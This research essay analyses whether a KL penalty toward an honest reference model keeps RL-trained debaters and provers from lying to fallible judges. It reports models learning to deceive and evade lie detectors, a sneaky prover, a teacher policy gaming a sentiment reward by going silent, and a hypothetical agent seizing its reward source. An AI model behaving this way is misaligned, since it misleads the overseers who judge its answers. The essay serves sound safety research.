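# Anchoring trained debaters and provers to an honest reference model with a KL penalty

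## Oversight games and the KL penalty

Developers finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often supply the score. For most other questions, the score has to come from a judge, either a person or another model, and judges make mistakes. A false answer that the judge believes scores as high as a true one, so a model that trains for long enough against such a judge tends to learn what the judge will believe, whether or not it is true.

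Two safeguards against this are often used together. Oversight games add a second player, an opponent or a judge trained on false claims, to check what the model says. A KL penalty reduces the model's reward more the further its writing departs from that of an earlier, frozen model. The penalty helps keep the writing fluent, but it is unclear whether it also helps keep the model honest.

### Debate

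*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. After training, one can skip the debate and use the opening answers.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers shows how that could be true. Alice announces how many primes there are below a billion, which the judge cannot check. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob, who can count as well as she can, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about thirty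 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Bob is competent, Alice does best to give the true count at the start.

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim holds in general, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium in which both debaters do this is an honest equilibrium. They supported this hope with a theorem about idealized players. A judge limited to fast computations can check a single unopposed answer only for problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

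Real judges and models may not fit this picture, as the same paper acknowledges. Two honest debaters might forget how to catch lies, and lying would then become a winning strategy again. The paper also concedes that training a superhuman model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Later protocols state explicit conditions for success. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that equilibrium play gives the right answer with high probability, provided that the answer does not depend on a small set of evidence and that the debaters claim only what they know.

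In current experiments the judge is usually a weaker model, standing in for people who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in two roles. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, as Bob it criticizes the solution, and a smaller model with frozen weights reads both and votes eight times. Each role's reward is its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Without Bob, the model soon learned to win votes with wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses debates about short stories that the judge cannot read, and rewards a debater according to the judge's confidence in its side. For comparison, the study also trained "consultants", models that argue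 for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Its training method also keeps the debaters close to a reference model, with a coefficient β that sets how strongly. A survey of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its game from the theory of interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover sends a message to a weaker verifier, who must answer a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and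 the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier looks there and answers no.

Such a verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it to say yes whenever yes is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it to say yes when the correct answer is no. Whether training produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier must commit before it sees the problem and before the prover chooses, the equilibria coincide with the complete and sound protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative, a failure they call "flood-the-zone". If both commit at once, the good equilibria still exist, but so does a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

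Soundness doesn't require an honest prover. In the plus-sign game, the prover still sends misleading coordinates at equilibrium, but they don't fool the verifier. Debate has the stronger goal of getting players to stop lying because lying makes them lose.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. They prompted a single prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover earned reward for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier trained on problems with known answers, including sneaky solutions to them, so it acted as a judge that improves. They also proved an equilibrium theorem, but it assumes provers that can compute any function, which no neural network can. They subtracted "a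 small KL regularization towards the initialization" from the prover's reward.

### KL divergence

That last phrase needs unpacking. Call the model in training the policy, π. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model from an earlier stage, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. Both are probability distributions over texts: given a question, each assigns some probability to every possible answer y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

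KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one true and one false. The reference model gives the true answer 90% of the time. After some training, the policy gives each answer half the time.

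| Answer | π_ref | π | ln(π/π_ref) | π · ln(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.588 | −0.294 |
| false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

The last column adds up to 0.511 nats. A policy that always gives the false answer has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, the maximum in this example. If the reference model gave the false answer only once in 22,026 tries, that policy's divergence would be 10 nats.

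The order of the two arguments matters. With the same numbers, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over what the reference model writes, is 0.368 nats for the even-handed policy. It is infinite for the policy that always gives the false answer, because that policy gives the reference model's most likely answer probability zero. Penalties in reinforcement learning use the other order, KL(π‖π_ref), called the reverse KL. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this direction most heavily penalises a policy that puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. It barely penalises a policy for what it has stopped writing. A policy can therefore drop a whole class of honest answers and be penalised only for how unlikely its replacements are under the reference model.

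Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the KL can also be measured per token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state that the KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at its successive tokens, over answers that the policy writes. A small figure per token can therefore mislead. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an answer of 500 tokens, and the policy can match the reference model almost everywhere while diverging sharply on the few tokens that turn a yes into a no.

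The two ways of counting can also train the model differently. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on the whole answer adjusts each token based on all the divergence that follows it, whereas a loss that treats the tokens separately adjusts each one based only on its own divergence. For example, an opening word might be equally likely under both models but lead the policy into claims the reference model would hardly ever make. Only the whole-answer penalty discourages that word. Tang and Munos showed that one common implementation in effect minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, so training settles on a different policy from the one the theory describes. Even the correct version has to estimate the divergence from samples, because there are too many possible answers to sum over.

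### The penalized objective and its optimum

Write r(y) for the judge's score of answer y. Training with a KL penalty then aims to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average E runs over answers from the policy and β, the penalty strength, is the reward lost per nat. The score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty builds up token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes. In a debate the score also depends on the opponent, so the formula describes what one debater should do against a fixed opponent and a fixed judge.

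The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So J reaches its maximum only when π equals π*.

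The optimal trained model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference", a name that an AI suggested. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the judge's scores as the evidence.

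For the two-answer question, the formula is easiest to use as odds. The odds of the false answer against the true one are the reference model's odds, 1 to 9, times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the false answer's score minus the true answer's. If the lie fully convinces the judge, the false answer scores 1 and the true one 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy then gives the false answer 23% of the time. With β = 0.455 it does so half the time, as in the table above. With β = 0.1 the odds are 22,026 times the reference model's, and the policy gives the false answer 99.96% of the time.

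Truth affects the formula only through the judge's scores, r, and the reference model's tendencies, π_ref. If the judge had scored the two answers correctly, the same tilt would have moved the policy towards the true one. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however well it scores, but language models of the usual design give every text some positive probability. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. A judge who scores from 0 to 10 needs a β ten times as large as one who scores from 0 to 1 for the same effect.

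### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the penalty to networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on existing examples, then improved it by reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory. These rewards are incomplete, and a network trained on them alone loses what it learned from real music. So the researchers kept a frozen copy of the network from before reinforcement learning and penalized divergence from it.

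Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a large language model, GPT-2, with a reward model that they had trained on people's choices between texts. They used the penalty to preserve variety, to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was valid, and, where labelers judged only the style of a passage, to keep the passage coherent and on topic. In one task they adjusted β to hold the policy's KL divergence from the original model at about 10 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, an early example of a KL budget. The concern for variety has a mathematical basis, since, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimal policy without the penalty writes only the top-scoring text.

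This list doesn't include honesty, and the penalty in that first experiment was unlikely to have promoted it. Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 news articles and 30 online posts for accuracy. Their reference model, the untrained GPT-2, got 6 right in each set, while the trained model got 29 and 26, mostly by copying whole sentences. If the penalty affected truthfulness at all, it pushed the trained model toward less accurate summaries. Five years later, Kirchner and colleagues applied their small penalty to both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so it was clearly not meant to prevent deception. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) still explains the penalty as a remedy for drifting language, over-optimization of the reward and forgetting.

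According to Lambert, the KL penalty remains the most popular way to restrain training on human feedback. Developers of reasoning and tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have begun to leave it out. Lambert links its smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Debaters and provers who must persuade a fallible judge lack that protection, so the original reason for the penalty still applies to them.

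### What is in dispute

The later hope is that if the reference model is honest and the penalty keeps the policy close to it, the policy should be close to honest too, even when the judge would reward a lie. The rest of the argument depends on whether this reasoning is sound.

Defenders of the KL penalty point to the formula for the optimal policy. A lie that the reference model would almost never tell starts from a tiny probability, and if β is large enough, no available reward can make it common. Sceptics answer that a policy can stay close to an honest agent without being honest, because a harmful lie may add very few nats of KL divergence, and because a model that imitates an honest agent can remain unsure what that agent would have done in a new situation. Others would rely on the game itself to produce honesty. If a good opponent or a sound verifier makes lying a losing strategy, training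 pushes towards the truth with or without the penalty, and if lying wins, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves towards lying.

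## The case that the penalty keeps a model honest

If training under a KL penalty comes close to the optimal policy, how often the trained model lies depends on how often the reference model lies, how much more the judge rewards lies than honest answers, and the penalty's strength, β. Developers cannot correct judge errors they haven't found, but they can choose a reference model that rarely lies and set β high. Defenders of the penalty argue that these two choices are enough to keep the trained model honest.

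### The judge's scores as evidence

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior and the judge's scores as evidence, and their derivation makes this more than an analogy. Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that answer y passes some test, so that exp(r(y)) is the probability itself. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the reference model wrote y, given that the answer passed:

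P(y | pass) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z

This is the optimal policy for β = 1. One could get the same distribution without training by sampling answers from the reference model and keeping those that pass a test.

Now suppose the test is a fallible judge that accepts every lie but only half of the honest answers. If the reference model lies once in 10,000 answers, about 2 in 10,000 of the accepted answers are lies. Despite the judge's strong bias, the filtered model still almost never lies, because the reference model produces so few lies for the judge to accept.

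A smaller β works like repeating the test. With β = 0.1, the weight exp(r/β) is the probability of passing raised to the tenth power, which is the chance of passing ten independent tests. Every lie passes all ten, but only one honest answer in 1,024 does, and lies make up about 9% of the answers that remain. β therefore sets how much weight the judge's verdict gets relative to the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, describes a weak penalty as treating the verdict as close to absolute truth and a strong one as leading to a modest update.

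On this view, the judge only needs to be reliable on the kinds of text that the reference model is likely to produce. A comment on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum post about the same result, calls staying close to existing data "very principled" if the model already predicts the world well. The feedback then only selects among texts the model was already likely to produce.

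In Bayes' rule, an answer becomes impossible if either the prior or the evidence gives it probability zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. There the evidence supplies the zero, because one sets the weight of every text containing a curse to zero and leaves the rest alone. Doing the same for lies would require a judge that recognizes every lie. Without one, the zero would have to come from the prior, but language models give every text some probability. The prior can therefore make lies rare but not impossible, so the argument needs an estimate of how rare they are.

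### How far the odds can move

If the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, as they do when the score is a share of votes, the penalty limits how much training can favor deceptive answers. As in the earlier two-answer example, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a deceptive answer against an honest one by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the deceptive answer's score minus the honest one's. Since Δ is at most 1, the odds rise by a factor of at most e^(1/β). The same limit holds for all deceptive answers together against all honest ones, because before normalization the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each deceptive answer by at most e^(1/β) and that of each honest answer by at least 1.

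The factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. The table gives the largest share of lies the optimal policy can reach, whatever the judge believes.

| Reference model's lies | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

This bound is the best argument for the penalty. It holds regardless of how capable the model is, what kind of lie it tells, or whether anyone has discovered the judge's weaknesses. More training moves the policy toward the optimum but not past it, and the optimum is unique, so training can't find a second, more deceptive one. A developer can also use the bound to choose β based on the highest lie rate they will accept. If the reference model lies once in 10,000 answers and the trained model may lie at most once in 100, β must be at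 least 0.22. If the reference model lies once in a million, 0.11 is enough.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the judge gives every lie the maximum score and every honest answer zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a less extreme problem, models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and works out exactly when training makes a bad behaviour more common. The result implies that training multiplies the odds of lying by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's lies, divided by the average over its honest answers. If this ratio is below 1, training reduces lying.

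Suppose the judge scores every honest answer 0.5 and every lie 0.3, except for one lie in a hundred, which fools it completely and scores 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of lying by 0.83. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1.6, and at β = 0.05 by 220. In all three cases the same judge scores honest answers higher on average. When the penalty is strong, that average difference determines whether lying becomes more or less likely, as Shapira and colleagues prove for the limit of weak optimization. The few lies that the judge most overrates determine it when the penalty is weak. A high β therefore limits how much damage the judge's errors can do and also makes its rare, extreme errors matter less. Shapira and colleagues add that if the reference model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, there is almost nothing for training to amplify.

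Debates need a little more care because the debater does not control its opponent's replies. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole exchange would tilt those replies too, as though the debater could count on favorable ones. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the best policy tilts only the player's own choices and leaves such outside events unchanged. Against a fixed opponent, the best score that the debater can expect from any point in the debate, minus the penalties still to come, lies between 0 and 1. The odds of a deceptive statement against an honest one therefore rise by at most a factor of e^(1/β) at each turn, although a long debate still gives the debater many turns in which to lie.

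### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to the optimal policy, which real training doesn't reach. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that, even in settings with several steps, a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A policy that falls 0.01 short at β = 0.2 is therefore 0.05 nats from the optimum. Where the table gives a maximum lie rate of 1.5%, such a policy could lie about 6.6% of the time, which loosens the bound noticeably but doesn't ruin the argument.

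The gap may be worse when β is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model can easily learn to repeat one high-scoring answer, but may be unable to represent the full posterior, with its varied mix of good answers. As β shrinks, training tends towards a few repeated outputs, which would be a problem for honesty if those outputs were lies. The theory is therefore most trustworthy when β is large. Even then, the penalty may offer less of an advantage than it seems to, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit penalty gains no more true reward than stopping training at the same divergence.

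The bound also applies to each question separately. A reference model that lies once in 10,000 answers on average might lie half the time on some subject, and even with β = 1, the share of lies on that subject could reach 73%. Defenders of the penalty therefore need a reference model that is honest on the questions where the judge is weak, which are often the hard or unfamiliar ones. Cohen and colleagues object that a model trained to imitate an honest agent can't be relied on for this, because in a new situation it may assign non-negligible probability to actions the agent would never take.

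### A test with a judge that prefers lies

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on the penalty and honesty. It introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts for an assistant, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

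Cundy and Gleave then simulated a judge with a known weakness. A lie detector trained on the language model's internal activations examines each reply. If it flags a reply, an expensive labeller who prefers the truth reviews it. Otherwise a cheap labeller who prefers the lie reviews it. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers choose between two replies at random, with odds that depend exponentially on the difference in points. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it about 12% of the time.

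The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, on the replies that the labellers had chosen, which produced the reference model. They trained a reward model on the labellers' choices, and then trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. A KL penalty, computed over whole answers, kept the policy close to the reference model. GPT-4o then classified the trained model's answers as truthful or deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

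Lies that the detector misses score higher than the truth, so if the model can find such lies, the optimal policy without a penalty would tell nothing else. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β rose, the rate of deception fell towards zero. The labels, the detector and the reward model were the same at every β, so the penalty caused the difference. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the penalty, usually regarded as a way to avoid degenerate text, was partly responsible for the model not learning to deceive.

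With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the KL coefficient β mattered much less. The training data then contained few undetected lies, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model never properly learned that such lies earned more reward. If so, the honesty came mainly from the detector and the reward model, and the penalty added little.

They also tried DPO, a method that learns directly from the chosen and rejected replies without having the model write its own. Deception stayed below 10% at every β. This may be because a model that never tries out its own answers has little chance to discover which lies succeed. But they varied β under DPO only with the 90% detector, and with that detector β made little difference under GRPO either. So the result doesn't settle whether DPO would need the penalty with a weaker detector.

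The sharp change under GRPO fits the theory, in which the odds depend exponentially on 1/β, but it doesn't confirm the theory's numbers. The reward model's scores have no fixed range, and GRPO normalizes them within each group of answers, so one cannot put the experiment's β into the odds bound. The experiment doesn't provide a safe value of β either. With β at its usual setting of 0.1 and a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained policy lied in 93% of its answers. When Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by training it on the true point values instead of the labellers' noisy choices, the policy became honest only if the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% before. A β that is sufficient for one judge can fail when the reward model reproduces the judge's mistakes more faithfully.

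The experiment is also limited by its use of a single dataset and simulated labellers. The original chat model had already been trained for honesty, although it still lied on 22% of the prompts, typically when the background text said that someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless. The reference model learned from labels that sometimes favoured lies. With a 70% detector, the labellers' probabilities imply that about 30% of the chosen replies were deceptive, but Cundy and Gleave found that their reference model had learned little of this deception.

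### The follow-up on larger models

A year later, the same group followed up with *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which used DolusChat to train Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and a range of Qwen models. The same β produces different amounts of divergence in models of different sizes, so they set a target divergence of 0.15 and had a controller adjust β during training. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median β was between 0.09 and 0.20, depending on the detector.

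With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This is encouraging about scale, but it doesn't repeat the earlier sweep of β because the divergence target stayed the same. The evidence that a stronger penalty by itself makes a lying model honest still comes mainly from the 2025 experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention a related study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who put a deception detector directly into the reinforcement learning reward. In that study, a strong enough KL penalty also prevented the model from learning to hide its deception.

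In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether a trained model's honesty comes from its reference model, as the Bayesian reading predicts. They compared two predictors of how often a trained model told undetected lies: how often its reference model did, and how strongly its reward model preferred such lies. In twelve of fourteen groups of runs, they could not distinguish the sizes of the two effects. Larger models had reward models that better reflected the labellers' preference for undetected lies, but their more honest reference models offset this. These are correlations across runs, and some other property of the models could explain them, but they are what one would expect if the penalty carries the reference model's honesty over to the trained model.

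The penalty can also pass on dishonesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured deception at three stages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. They used both the judging instructions from the 2025 study and stricter ones that also count misleading omissions.

| Model | Deceptive answers, 2025 instructions | Deceptive answers, stricter instructions |
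|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 23.5% | 30% |
| Reference model | 39% | 47% |
| Trained policy | 57.5% | 74% |

When the two sets of instructions led to different verdicts, a person who could not see either verdict agreed with the stricter set in 55 of 81 cases and with the older set in 24. Unlike in the 2025 result, the reference model had clearly learned to lie from its labels before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning then added more lies while staying close to the target divergence. Moving the probability of one option in a two-way choice from 47% to 74% takes only about 0.15 nats of divergence, so a target of that size allows such a shift.

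A defender of the penalty can accept these figures. The odds of deception rose by a factor of 3.2 during reinforcement learning, which is a serious problem when the reference model lies in almost half of its answers. If the reference model lied once in 10,000 answers, the same factor would raise that to about three in 10,000. This reply depends on keeping β fixed, because a fixed target of 0.15 nats would allow the trained model to lie in up to about 3% of its answers.

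It is also unclear how much of this applies to the most capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can always identify the lie in DolusChat from the conversation itself, and they tested no models that reason at length before answering. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the β values they used would be practical for such models, since developers train them with ever weaker penalties. If scores lie between 0 and 1, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the limit on the odds factor from 148 to about 485 million.

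## The case that imitating an honest agent gives no guarantee

The odds bound depends on how often the reference model lies, which nobody can measure on questions that haven't been asked yet. Developers have a model trained to imitate people, and some reason to think those people were honest. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is much weaker protection than it seems. The KL penalty should enforce the rule in the title, with a trusted person as the "I". In practice, it keeps the trained model close to a prediction of that person. A careful predictor is uncertain about what the person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person wouldn't take. Reinforcement learning can then favor those actions.

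### Divergence in the wrong direction

The argument involves three distributions over texts: the honest agent's, the reference model's and the policy's. Imitation training makes KL(agent‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. Safety requires KL(policy‖agent) to be small too, but the first two don't guarantee this, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

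Suppose every answer is either honest or a lie. The honest agent never lies, while the reference model and the policy both lie once in 100 answers. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then zero, and the agent's divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the agent is infinite, because the policy sometimes lies and the agent never does. Making the lies rarer in both models can bring the agent's divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero, but the policy's divergence from the agent stays infinite as long as the policy ever lies.

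The policy still lies only once in 100 answers, so the infinite divergence is not very serious here. A bigger worry is that making an imitator's rare lies even rarer barely improves its training loss. An imitator that lies once in 100 answers is 0.01 nats from the honest agent, and one that lies once in 10,000 is 0.0001 nats away, so going from the first to the second improves the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But using the second as the reference model instead of the first doubles the divergence of a policy that always lies, from 4.6 nats to 9.2. The penalty for lying therefore depends on the probabilities that imitation training does least to correct, and training corrects them only in situations that the demonstrations cover.

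### A predictor that keeps every hypothesis

The main theorem concerns an idealized reference model, a Bayesian imitator. The imitator starts with a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which has a prior weight and gives probabilities for the next action. After each observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.

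Cohen and colleagues use the broadest version, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. In keeping with Occam's razor, shorter programs get more prior weight. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. No computer can run the procedure exactly, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well.

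The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it or picks it out. A string of a million zeros has a short description, but the results of a million coin flips almost certainly don't.

### Why an honest demonstrator doesn't help

In the theorem, trusted people choose the first actions, and then an agent that maximizes some reward takes over. For the rest of the agent's life, there is a limit on its total KL divergence from a Solomonoff imitator of those people. An event E is any condition on the history so far, and it is unprecedented if the history has never met it before. Cohen and colleagues prove that once a simple unprecedented event occurs, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while keeping a bounded KL divergence from the imitator, whoever the trusted people were.

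1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators, such as "they are always honest". Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with an expected reward above some target and predicts that the demonstrators will follow it.
2. The variant needs extra code to describe E, the reward and the target, and to run the search. Call the extra length Δ bits. The variant's prior weight is then at least 2^−Δ times that of the original hypothesis.
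3. Until E happens, the two hypotheses give identical predictions. No amount of data up to that point can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every hypothesis has such a variant, so when E happens the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than Δ · ln 2, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

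In symbols,

KL(policy‖imitator) < Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d

Here d is a constant for the search procedure and a few if-statements. The target term is the hardest to interpret because it describes the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. But a slight adjustment to the target can make that product a simple number.

The bound has no term for the demonstrators' honesty, the complexity of the policy's eventual behavior, or the length of the agent's life. The complexity of the behavior doesn't matter because the program describes a search rather than its result, so an intricate deception needs no more bits than a crude one. A policy can imitate the reference model until E happens, which adds no divergence, and then switch to seeking reward. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator's weight moves to the variants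 that predicted them, and further reward-seeking adds almost no divergence.

The theorem is alarming only if behavior that earns nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, and give the example of an agent whose surest way to get permanent high reward is to seize control of whatever issues the reward. For a debater facing a fallible judge, the equivalent assumption is that some false claims win more reliably than true ones.

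Cohen and colleagues describe d as small but give no figure. If Δ were 300 bits, the bound would be 208 nats, far above the budget of about 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used on short texts. But the 208 nats are incurred only once, and at 0.02 nats per token a policy reaches that total after 10,400 tokens, fewer than an AI agent can use on a single long task. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

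### More demonstrations barely raise the threshold

Collecting more demonstrations brings the imitator closer to the demonstrators in familiar situations, but the bound has no term for the amount of data. Data helps here only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, so the agent must wait for an event that takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life.

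They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "this is step T", each of which happens exactly once and takes about as many bits to describe as T itself does. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event still to come.

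That particular step is too far off to matter to any real agent. But specifying even an arbitrary step number T takes only about log₂ T bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. That is about 20 bits near step one million and 40 bits near step one trillion, so a million times more experience would raise the bound by only about 20 bits, or 14 nats. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

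None of this makes the imitator dangerous by itself. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not take over the world, because no human has ever done so and the attempt would be a terrible imitation. Cohen and Hutter also reject the hypothesis that people act like people in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones, calling it a "curiously cumbersome" model of the data. The variants in the proof are hypotheses of this kind. Their argument is compatible with the proof, because a hypothesis with a billionth of the weight almost never affects what the imitator writes. Under a KL penalty, though, that weight means the behavior adds about 21 nats of KL divergence, and an optimizer will accept the resulting penalty if the reward is large enough.

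### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The policy, a small network that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities, wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

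An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They instead built a hard limit into the policy, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

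With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which is worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into 256 tokens and so increases the reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the policy to change the spacing or reliably produce empty replies, but the policy still used almost all of it moving in that direction.

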